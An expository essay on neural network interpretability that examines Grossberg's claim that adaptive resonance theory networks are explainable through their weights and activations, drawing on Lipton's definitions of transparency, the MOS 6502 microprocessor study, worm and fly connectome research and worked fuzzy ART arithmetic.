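# Whether learned weights and activation dynamics make neural networks interpretable

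## What weights and activations are, and the claim made for them

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Such networks classify medical images, forecast electricity demand and, at a much larger scale, generate chatbot text. A network learns the rule it follows from examples, not from a programmer, and the rule takes the form of a long list of numbers. The people who use the network often cannot say what the rule is or why a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability research tries to answer these questions.

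In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Grossberg argues that the learned weights and momentary activations of adaptive resonance theory (ART) networks together explain their predictions. ART, which he introduced in 1976, is a family of networks that learn when an input matches a stored expectation well enough. He also argues that deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks behind most current AI, offers no such explanation. Judging these claims requires some idea of what weights and activations are, and what it would mean to explain anything with them.

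### A network small enough to work by hand

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. Most units also add a constant, called the bias, to the sum. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. A common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The network's architecture specifies which units there are, how they connect and which function each one computes.

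Jurafsky and Martin work through a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two units between the inputs and the output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Counting biases, the network has nine weights. The four that lead from the inputs to h1 and h2 all equal 1, and the biases of those two units are 0 and −1. The output unit has weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. (The textbook version applies ReLU to the output as well, which changes none of the results.)

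Suppose x1 is on and x2 is off. The inputs add up to 1, so h1 is 1. The bias of −1 brings the sum for h2 down to 0, so h2 is 0, and the output is 1 − 0 = 1. Now turn both inputs on. The sum is 2, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The full set of cases looks like this:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
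| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the simple kind then in use could compute it, but two layers can. The unit h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 comes on only when both are, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count.

The nine weights encode the rule and are the same in every row of the table, while the activations differ from row to row and show how the rule applied to each case. Interpreting the network takes both. To understand what h2 does, for example, one must know when it comes on and that its weight to the output is −2. Activations also lose information. h1 and h2 have the same values in both middle rows, so nobody could tell from those units alone which input was on.

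Anyone who has the weights, architecture and input of a network like this one can recompute every activation, so a record of the activations adds no information, but it helps people understand what the weights mean. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, its activations to the program's memory while it runs, and its architecture to the machine that runs it. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Olah argues that a weight is similar because it describes how earlier activations affect later ones, and people can understand it only if they understand the activations at both ends.

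The textbook's small network has nine hand-set weights, but real networks get theirs through training. In the usual procedure, backpropagation, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over many examples. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed while the network answers. The process never produces anything a programmer could read. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk, contrasts this with ordinary software, explaining that the training objective turns directly into weights with no source code in between. People came up with the labels "counts the inputs" and "both are on" by looking at the small network, and a trained network comes without such labels.

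### Grossberg's claim

Grossberg calls an activation a short-term memory (STM) trace and a weight a long-term memory (LTM) trace, because activations come and go with each input while weights carry what the network has learned from one input to the next. ART's predictions are "explainable using both its activity patterns" (STM traces) and its adaptive weights (LTM traces).

He supports both halves of the claim. For LTM, he cites fuzzy ARTMAP, a version of ART that learns to predict outcomes. He writes that people can translate its weights, at any stage of its learning, into IF-THEN rules that give the input features, and their ranges, that predict a given result. One of his examples is a network that uses symptoms, treatments and test results to predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. The hospital has more reason to trust the forecast if its staff can read the rules. For STM, he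 cites what he calls the critical feature pattern, the features that remain active once the network has matched an input against its expectation.

Grossberg (2025), in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, repeats the verdict. ART is trustworthy because it is explainable, he writes there, and deep learning is untrustworthy because it is not. He again equates STM with the activations of cells and LTM with adaptive weights. (He mentions a medium-term memory too, but it does not enter into what he writes about explanation.)

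The claim combines two distinct questions. The first is what the network has learned, which concerns its behaviour across all the inputs it might receive. The second is why it gave a particular response to a particular input. A hospital planner may care mostly about the general rule, while a patient may care mostly about the forecast in her own case. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, make a similar distinction, calling explanations of the whole network "global" and explanations of a single prediction "local", with explanations of a group of similar inputs in between. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, separate why a model made one decision from the broader question of how it solves a whole class of problems.

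The word "both" in Grossberg's claim matters because weights and activations each help answer the question about learning and the question about a single response. He writes that inspecting an active critical feature pattern can "explain" (the quotation marks are his) what a category, a unit that stands for a group of similar inputs, has learned. Here an activation is evidence about learning. In the small network, a weight helps explain a single response, since the network output 0 when both inputs were on because h1 was 2, h2 was 1, and the weight between h2 and the output was −2.

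### What could count as an answer

"Explainable" and "interpretable" are used loosely, and a network can meet one definition but not another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he proposed some definitions. He uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how the model itself works, and finds three versions of it in the literature.

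Lipton calls the strictest form of transparency simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This depends far more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton notes that a linear model with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience and memory are so limited that what counts as reasonable can vary by only a few orders of magnitude.

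A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. Lipton warns that a weight can look meaningful and still be fragile, which matters for reading rules out of weights. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weakened immune system, so putting that weight into words may mislead.

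The remaining version, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning came with no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. His distinctions are still in use, but this one has drifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026)

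 defines algorithmic transparency as a process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. By that standard every network with published weights qualifies, including ones that nobody understands.

The nine-weight network is simulatable, and its parts have meanings. Its weights were not learned, so there is no learning procedure to understand. The interpretability Grossberg claims for ART is mostly decomposability, in the form of rules whose conditions name features and ranges. He also makes large claims for ART's learning procedure, mainly that ART does not suddenly lose what it has learned. But people can understand a learning procedure well and still find the resulting weights hard to interpret, as with linear models that have thousands of inputs.

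Explanations that a person or a second system makes afterwards differ from all of these. Lipton calls them post-hoc. They include sentences that justify a decision, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, and lists of similar past cases. Such explanations can be useful and require no change to the model, but they may have little to do with how it works. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another learned to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's sentences could sound right regardless of how the first chose its moves. Lipton observes that people also give such explanations, as when admissions officers credited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that hid racial or gender discrimination.

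The problem persists with natural language autoencoders, recent tools that describe a language model's internal state in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives as an example the description that the model is deciding to soften bad news. A reader would find this highly plausible, but it could still be wrong about what the model is doing.

### The argument in four premises

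Grossberg does not set his claim out in steps. The version below is a reconstruction, original here and not his wording, which lets evidence bear on each step separately:

1. A network's weights and activations, together with its architecture and the input, fix its behaviour.
2. The parts of that record have meanings that people can state.
3. Those meanings are faithful, in that they describe what actually produces the behaviour.
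4. The resulting account is short enough for people to use.

Therefore the network is interpretable.

The numbers in a network that runs on a computer determine its behaviour almost by definition, since the output is the result of arithmetic on them. Some philosophers think this already amounts to an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, discuss an eighteen-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade can be deduced from the network's weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode the image. On a classic account of scientific explanation, which requires a valid deduction from laws and facts, this deduction explains the grade. A bigger network makes the deduction longer, but it remains valid. Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity does make the explanation harder to understand, and they take interpretation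 to be the process of turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

Their distinction is a good one, but Grossberg wants explanations that let people rely on a system for medical and financial decisions, and a deduction with millions of steps does not help a doctor decide whether to believe the grade. Deep networks also pass this test as easily as ART does, so if passing it were enough, he could not contrast the two.

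Whether the parts have meanings that can be stated depends on the network. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour can remain opaque even to someone with complete knowledge of its low-level components, and that its units or layers need not correspond to steps a person would recognise. Olah reports that many neurons (single units of an artificial network) do not fit any single description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful, holding in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. But they also say that success depends on a further principle, which they describe as a conjecture.

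Faithfulness is the easiest condition to overlook, because an unfaithful account can be clear, persuasive and even correct about every output. A student who knows some logic might say that the small network checks for x1 without x2, checks for x2 without x1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. This description gets all four cases right, but it is false of the network, which has no unit for either check and treats the two cases identically from h1 and h2 onwards. Gauderis and colleagues would call the student's account behaviourally faithful, because its outputs match, but not explanatorily faithful, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well.

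Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Suppose someone labels h1 "at least one input is on", with a value of 1 for yes. The label works for three of the four input combinations. With both inputs on, it predicts an output of 1 − 2 = −1, but the network gives 0 because h1 actually counts how many inputs are on. If the two inputs never came on together in practice, this error would never occur and the label would be good enough. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for this kind of graded standard. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail somewhere, and it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

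Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. People judge plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation seems, and if they could see directly whether it was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text, supposedly to show what drove a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, even though every highlight would misreport what the model had relied on.

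Researchers disagree over whether brevity belongs in the definition at all. Zhang and colleagues count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer, because its terms are understandable ones. Olah likewise expects that understanding a large network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, and does not regard that as a defeat. Gauderis and colleagues do build brevity in. They split the cost of conveying a model's behaviour into two lengths:

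L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation. The second is the length of the corrections still needed to recover the behaviour from that explanation, so it measures lost faithfulness. They propose to make the explanation as short as possible while keeping this loss below a limit that the user chooses. The limit rules out explanations like "it is a mathematical function", which is very short and applies to any component but is uninformative. Brevity matters for Grossberg's purposes because he recommends ART to people who must act on its predictions.

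The conclusion follows only if a single account is meaningful, faithful and brief. A complete list of weights is perfectly faithful but far too long, and a one-line summary may be false. Designing a network to have readable parts does not guarantee such an account. Jacovi and Goldberg recall that researchers considered attention mechanisms, which weigh some words more heavily than others in language models, inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on what the attention values revealed. They ask that "inherently interpretable" models face the same tests as explanations made afterwards. Those tests would apply to the rules that people read out of ART's weights as much as to any account of a deep network.

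## Full records that did not explain: a microprocessor and mapped nervous systems

The first of the four premises is that a network's weights, activations and architecture, together with the input, fix its behaviour. People who have all of these may still be unable to explain what the network does. Researchers had this problem with a microprocessor, even though they could simulate every transistor. They had a different problem with animals, because a map of the connections between nerve cells leaves out much of what drives the cells' activity.

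### What a complete record contains

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) describes a computing system as a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. Each node stores a value and updates it at every step, using its current value, the values of the nodes that feed it and, in some cases, a piece of the input. The paper calls the connections and the nodes' functions the system's "source code", and the values stored at a given moment its state. Anyone with the source code, the starting state and the input can work out every later state.

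In a trained network, the weights and architecture make up the source code. Some networks start afresh with each input, so the input completes the record. Others carry something over. Take a single unit that adds its previous activation to each new input:

h(new) = ReLU(x + h(old))

If h starts at 0, an input of 1 gives an activation of 1, and the same input a moment later gives 2. The weights and the input alone are not enough to predict which activation will occur.

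A network that generates text assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A record that accounts for a particular answer must also include these random choices.

Grossberg's own models also contain medium-term memory (MTM), which his claim about explanation leaves out. In *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) he names mathematical laws for short-term, medium-term and long-term memory together as the foundation of biological neural network models. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, gives the equations. MTM keeps track of how worn out a signal is. Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing a chemical transmitter, and a cell that has been signalling hard runs low on it. If y is the amount available, it changes over time like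 this:

dy/dt = H(K − y) − L·f·y

The first term refills the supply towards a maximum, K, at a rate set by H. The second drains it. Here f is the signal the cell is sending, which depends on its activation, and L sets how quickly a given signal uses the transmitter up. What one cell contributes to the next is then a product:

contribution = f · y · D · z

In this product z is the LTM trace, or learned weight, and D is a constant connection strength that belongs to the architecture.

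Suppose H, K, L and D all equal 1 and the learned weight z is 2. A cell that has been silent for a long time has a full supply, so y is 1. When it begins to send a signal of 1, the next cell receives 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. If the signal continues, y falls until refilling and draining balance, which happens when 1 − y = y, or y = 1/2. The next cell then receives only 1, even though the activation and the weight haven't changed.

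Grossberg gives this mechanism two jobs. It stops a resonance, the sustained state that follows a good match between input and expectation, from going on indefinitely. It also lets the network drop a category that has led to a wrong prediction and search for a better one. Someone who asks why the network abandoned a category may therefore need to know y. The omission is easy to repair if a full history is available, since y depends only on its starting value and on the activations up to that point. A snapshot of STM and LTM traces is incomplete, though, at least for the models that use MTM. (Grossberg notes that not every signal needs it.)

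### Why a simulation is not yet an explanation

With the missing pieces added, the first premise looks safe for any network that runs on a computer, but a full record may not explain how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that after training, researchers have every weight and every elementary operation, and can compute any internal value. They accepted this as a complete description. Yet at the time nobody could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or chooses a move in the board game Go, except by referring back to the weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and Lillicrap and Kording thought people understood that code and the learning process much better than the trained network.

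Gurushankar and Grover think a simulation fails as an explanation because it stores everything without summarising it. Like Gauderis and colleagues, they want an explanation to be both short and faithful, and they propose a practical test of understanding. Someone who understands a system should be able to give it a new behaviour with as few changes as possible, without trying every change in turn. The idea goes back to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who argued that understanding something means being able to fix it.

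The nine-weight network illustrates the test. Suppose its owner now wants an output of 1 whenever at least one input is on. Only the last row of the table has to change, from 0 to 1. A person who has only the nine numbers must experiment to find a way to do this, but a person who knows that h2 comes on only when both inputs do, and that its weight of −2 cancels the count, can see that a weight of −1 would work. The output in the last row becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the other rows stay the same because h2 is 0 in all of them.

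No general method can pass this test for every system. Gurushankar and Grover prove that, for some classes of problem, no computer program could find the required changes in every case. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, a classic result that limits what one program can determine about the behaviour of others. The proof does not rule out success with particular systems, and they work through several small ones, but success requires something about the system that makes it easier to understand than an arbitrary one.

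### The microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a device that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon of several chips through a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 main transistors connect. The simulation built on this map was accurate enough to run commercial games. The chip had no randomness, and the simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

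The team treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal and simulated ten seconds of each. The games only started up and nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and the team had not reconstructed the hardware for a joystick.

Computer science students learn a good explanation of how this chip works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, for example to add the contents of two registers (small stores inside the chip). A decoder switches on the circuits for that instruction, an arithmetic unit does the addition, and the processor stores the result and reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of their analyses would lead towards this description.

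In one analysis, an ablation study, Jonas and Kording disabled a single transistor by forcing it permanently on, checked whether each game still drew its first picture, and repeated this for every transistor. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 were essential to two games and 186 to just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. A similar result in nerve cells might have tempted researchers to announce the discovery of Donkey Kong cells and Space Invaders cells, but whether a game can start without a transistor gives only indirect evidence of what that transistor does.

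Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose switching rate varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as physiologists look for nerve cells that respond to certain images. A few switched much more often at some brightness levels than at others. But they knew the chip's design, and none of the five examples they displayed directly helped set the brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Anyone who labels a neural network unit by what its activation correlates with risks the same mistake of treating a correlation as the unit's function.

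Some of the other analyses produced correct findings. One statistical method, which tests whether one signal helps predict another, correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals with known purposes. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. Brain researchers would normally take such matches as a sign that they had found something important to how the brain works. Here the matches revealed that the processor has a clock and uses memory, but not how it adds.

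The experiment clearly shows that a complete record of a system is not an explanation of it. A good explanation of the microprocessor existed, but the analyses did not recover it from the record. This gives no reason to think that complex systems are beyond explanation, since people do understand this one. Its designers knew what the parts were for before they built them.

The comparison with neural networks needs some care, because a processor runs whatever program it is given. Olah compares a network's weights to a program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. In those terms, Jonas and Kording analysed the machine and its changing state, but not the code of the games. That was reasonable, since they wanted to know how the chip computes. Someone who wanted to know why the ape in Donkey Kong throws barrels would read the code. Likewise, a study of a trained network that covered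 only its wiring and activity, but not its weights, would miss most of what the network had learned.

### What might have worked

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the study controversial. An obvious objection is that the tools were fine but the experiments were crude. Jonas and Kording partly agree. Starting up a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and they write that the ablations could have meant more if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. They also suggest methods that look explicitly for hierarchy or compare several processors. Neuro4ML, an online course, proposes recording and disabling transistors while a player tries to move left, to trace how the controller's signal becomes movement on the screen. It adds that disabling several parts at a time may tell more than disabling them singly. That makes sense for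 any system where losing one part may have no visible effect because another does the same work.

Another reply is that the neuroscientists lacked a theory. Brown (2014) had already imagined, in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a researcher who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She has located a function but still has no idea how the computer works. Brown argues that neuroscience keeps discovering effects without a strong account of the mechanisms that produce them. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about their chip, saying that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

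This reply seems to me the most important because it changes what we should expect from a full record. Such a record is excellent for checking a proposed explanation but of little help in finding one.

 Someone who suspects that a group of transistors forms an adder can feed it pairs of numbers and see whether sums come out.

### Wiring diagrams of worms and flies

Neuroscientists rarely have anything like the chip's record. Their closest equivalent is the connectome, a map of an animal's nerve cells and the synapses, or contact points, between them. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists published its connectome nearly 40 years ago. According to *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), the mapping took a decade of tracing cells with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images.

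In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the map predicts the way signals travel between nerve cells. They bred worms whose nerve cells fire when a beam of light hits them and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one cell in the head and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of cells, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, a signal reliably travelled from one cell to the other, either directly or through cells in between.

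They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, taking the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from data on gene activity. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly, but the overall fit was poor. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, it scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Randi and colleagues next fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any new connections. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

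The measurements differed from what the wiring suggested partly because nerve cells also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they do not touch, and a connectome does not include these signals. In 18 mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the wiring. One cell, called RID, has few and weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it in normal worms strongly activated three types of cell that, based on the wiring, should not have responded. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent.

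The experiment was limited because the worms were immobilised and came from a strain that moves much more slowly than ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain some of the mismatch. But many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no detectable signal, and that finding does not depend on the simulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, although some features of the wiring predict activity well.

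None of this contradicts the first premise, because a connectome is an incomplete record. The equivalent for an artificial neural network would be a list of which units connect, with rough estimates of the weights. Kyllmann and Keesey warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional connection strengths, and that a connectome omits how excitable each cell is and how its connections change over time.

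Suppose a researcher knows all the connections in the nine-weight network and their weights, but not the bias of h2. Three quite different rules fit this wiring diagram. If the bias is −1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. If it is −2, h2 never comes on and the output counts the inputs that are on. If it is 0, h2 always equals h1 and the output is never positive. A single recording of h2 with both inputs on would distinguish these cases, because h2 would be 1, 0 or 2 respectively.

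*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing something similar for larger networks. Wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but adding recordings from a small subset of its cells can. The recordings help because the cells influence one another, so a wrong guess about an unrecorded cell tends to produce a mismatch with the recorded ones.

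Knowing what a circuit is for can also fill the gaps. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system. They took the connections from the connectome and used deep learning to set the unknown values so that the model could detect motion. Its predictions of how individual cells respond agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Lappalainen and colleagues found that this approach is more likely to work when each cell connects to few others. Such sparse connections are common in brains, but in many artificial networks every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next.

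Sometimes a wiring diagram even suggests the explanation. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two groups of fly cells, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, that sit between two kinds of visual cell, LC10a and LC10c. LC10a excites TuTuA1, which inhibits LC10c. LC10c excites TuTuA2, which inhibits LC10a. Each side can silence the other, like a toggle switch. The switch was also wired to cells involved in aggression, which suggested that the fly's internal state might flip it. Experiments later confirmed that aggressive behaviour depended on the switch. Biologists could understand this circuit because they already knew what a toggle switch looks like and roughly what the LC10 cells respond to.

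### Many settings, one rhythm

The first premise is that a network's numbers determine its behaviour, but Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) found that different numbers can produce the same behaviour. They studied a small cluster of nerve cells in the lobster's stomach that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order. Their model had three cells and seven synapses. They used five versions of each of two cells and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to overwhelming. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

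About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. To pick out the realistic ones, Prinz and colleagues kept only those in which 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all the circuits. Every combination of cell versions appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged over the full set of strengths. The exception was the synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell, which is weak in real lobsters and was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of the working circuits.

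A list of one circuit's settings would therefore be a poor explanation of the rhythm, since hundreds of thousands of other lists work equally well. The weak LP-to-PY synapse is more informative, because nearly all the working circuits share it. The simulations also showed why some circuits failed. In certain circuits, PY fired before LP instead of after it. Both cells fire as they recover from inhibition by a pacemaker cell, and in these circuits the pacemaker inhibited LP mainly through a slow synapse and PY mainly through a fast one, so PY recovered first. For many other circuits, Prinz and colleagues found no obvious reason for the behaviour, although they had set every value themselves.

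Whether real animals vary as much as the models is less certain. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is the right way to find out. Their objection concerns lobsters more than the logic of the result, which needs only the simulated circuits: knowing what a network does is not enough to recover its settings. (Whether a single artificial network, with all its settings known, can have several correct explanations is a separate problem.)

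### What full access changes

Researchers who study artificial networks have few of the biologists' difficulties. They can read every weight and activation exactly, so they don't have to infer connection strengths from synapse counts. No chemicals act between units outside the listed connections. If researchers fix any random draws, they get the same result each time they run the same input, and they can change one number and leave the rest alone. Gurushankar and Grover assume such access in their definition and admit that the assumption is very optimistic for brains.

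Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages with their chip, so access alone does not make a system understandable. But it does allow the experiments they wished for. A researcher can design inputs that exercise one computation at a time, switch off units in groups, and compare several networks trained on the same task. Researchers still need an idea of which parts to look for, and in most deep networks nobody specifies this in advance. ART networks are designed with candidate parts. The architecture assigns each category its own unit, and the weights attached to that unit are supposed to record what the category's members have in common.

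## How adaptive resonance networks turn weights into rules

Grossberg's claim depends on what a category's weights store after training. In a network trained by backpropagation, an error at the output changes weights throughout the network, and a single weight may end up serving many purposes. In ART, an input can change a category's weights only if it resembles what the category already stores, and it leaves the other categories' weights unchanged. Each category's weights will therefore plausibly describe one group of inputs. In one widely used version of ART, simple arithmetic shows exactly how they do this.

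### From input to resonance

Grossberg describes a network with a feature layer, whose units respond to properties of the input, and a category layer, which has one unit for each category. A third part, the orienting system, checks how well the two layers match.

An input activates some feature units. Their signals travel through learned weights to the category layer, where the categories inhibit one another. In the simplest version, only the category that receives the strongest total signal stays active.

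The winning category then sends signals back to the feature layer, again through learned weights. These signals make up the category's expectation, a record of the features that earlier inputs in the category had in common. A feature unit stays active only if the input contains its feature and the expectation includes it. Inhibition turns off the rest. The features whose units stay active make up the critical feature pattern.

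Next comes the match test. The orienting system compares the amount of activity that survived with the size of the original input, using a setting called vigilance, which fixes how close a match must be. If I is the input, X* the surviving pattern and ρ the vigilance, and the bars stand for the number of active features, the network rejects the category when

ρ·|I| > |X*|

Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash, and the winning category's expectation includes fever, cough and headache. The input has three features, so |I| is 3. Only fever and cough stay active after matching, so |X*| is 2. With vigilance at 0.7, the category fails because 0.7 × 3 is 2.1, which is more than 2. The orienting system then shuts the category off, which Grossberg calls a reset. The feature layer returns to the full input, and the network tests the next-best category.

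With vigilance at 0.6, the left side is only 1.8 and the category passes. The two layers now keep each other active in a resonance, and the weights change only during this state. Learning removes headache from the category's expectation because this patient did not have one. It does not add the rash, because learning can only remove features. An unused category starts with every feature in its expectation, so it matches any input. After the category has learned from many patients, its expectation contains only the features they all shared.

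Vigilance therefore controls how general the categories become. Grossberg reports a simulation in which a network learned the first 20 letters of the alphabet from their pixels. At a vigilance of 0.5, it formed four categories, one of which included A, B, C and D. At 0.8, it formed nine, and C no longer shared a category with A and B. At the maximum of 1, every letter would have had its own category. Four categories are quicker to read than nine but give less information about each letter.

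### Why a list of weights is a box

Symptoms that are simply present or absent make for easy reading, but most measurements come in degrees. Fuzzy ART handles features that take any value from 0 to 1. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, call it arguably the most widely used ART model. It usually receives each feature twice, once as its value and once as 1 minus its value. This is complement coding. With two features, a1 and a2, the input becomes

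I = (a1, a2, 1 − a1, 1 − a2)

and its four entries always add up to 2. Each category has a matching list of four weights, w, which serves both for choosing the category and for its expectation. Three formulas then run the whole cycle:

choice = |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|)

match = |I ∧ w| / |I|

w(new) = β(I ∧ w) + (1 − β)w

The symbol ∧ means "take the smaller of each pair of entries", and the bars now mean "add up the entries". The category with the highest choice value wins, and it passes the test if its match is at least as high as the vigilance. The constant α is a small positive number that matters mainly for breaking ties. The learning rate β is above 0 and at most 1. A rate of 1 is called fast learning, and it reduces the last formula to w(new) = I ∧ w.

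Under fast learning, each weight equals the smallest value its entry has taken among all the inputs the category has learned. The first two weights are therefore the lowest values of the two features. The other two are the lowest values of 1 − a1 and 1 − a2, so subtracting them from 1 gives the highest values of the features. Together, the four weights give a lower and an upper limit for each feature, which form a rectangle on a graph with one feature along each axis. With more features the shape has more dimensions, but ART researchers still call it a box.

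Take a category with the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3). The lower limits are 0.2 and 0.5. The upper limits are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In words, the weights mean "feature 1 between 0.2 and 0.4, feature 2 between 0.5 and 0.7". Now an input arrives with feature 1 at 0.5 and feature 2 at 0.6, slightly outside the box:

| | a1 | a2 | 1 − a1 | 1 − a2 | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
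| weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

If α is small enough to ignore, the choice value is 1.5/1.6, or about 0.94. Suppose the network has one other category, which has learned a single input at (0.9, 0.1). Its choice value is 0.55, so the first category wins. The winning category's match is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

At a vigilance of 0.7, the category passes, and its new weights are in the bottom row of the table. The third weight has dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises the upper limit of feature 1 from 0.4 to 0.5, just far enough to include the new input. The box now covers 0.2 to 0.5 on feature 1 and still covers 0.5 to 0.7 on feature 2.

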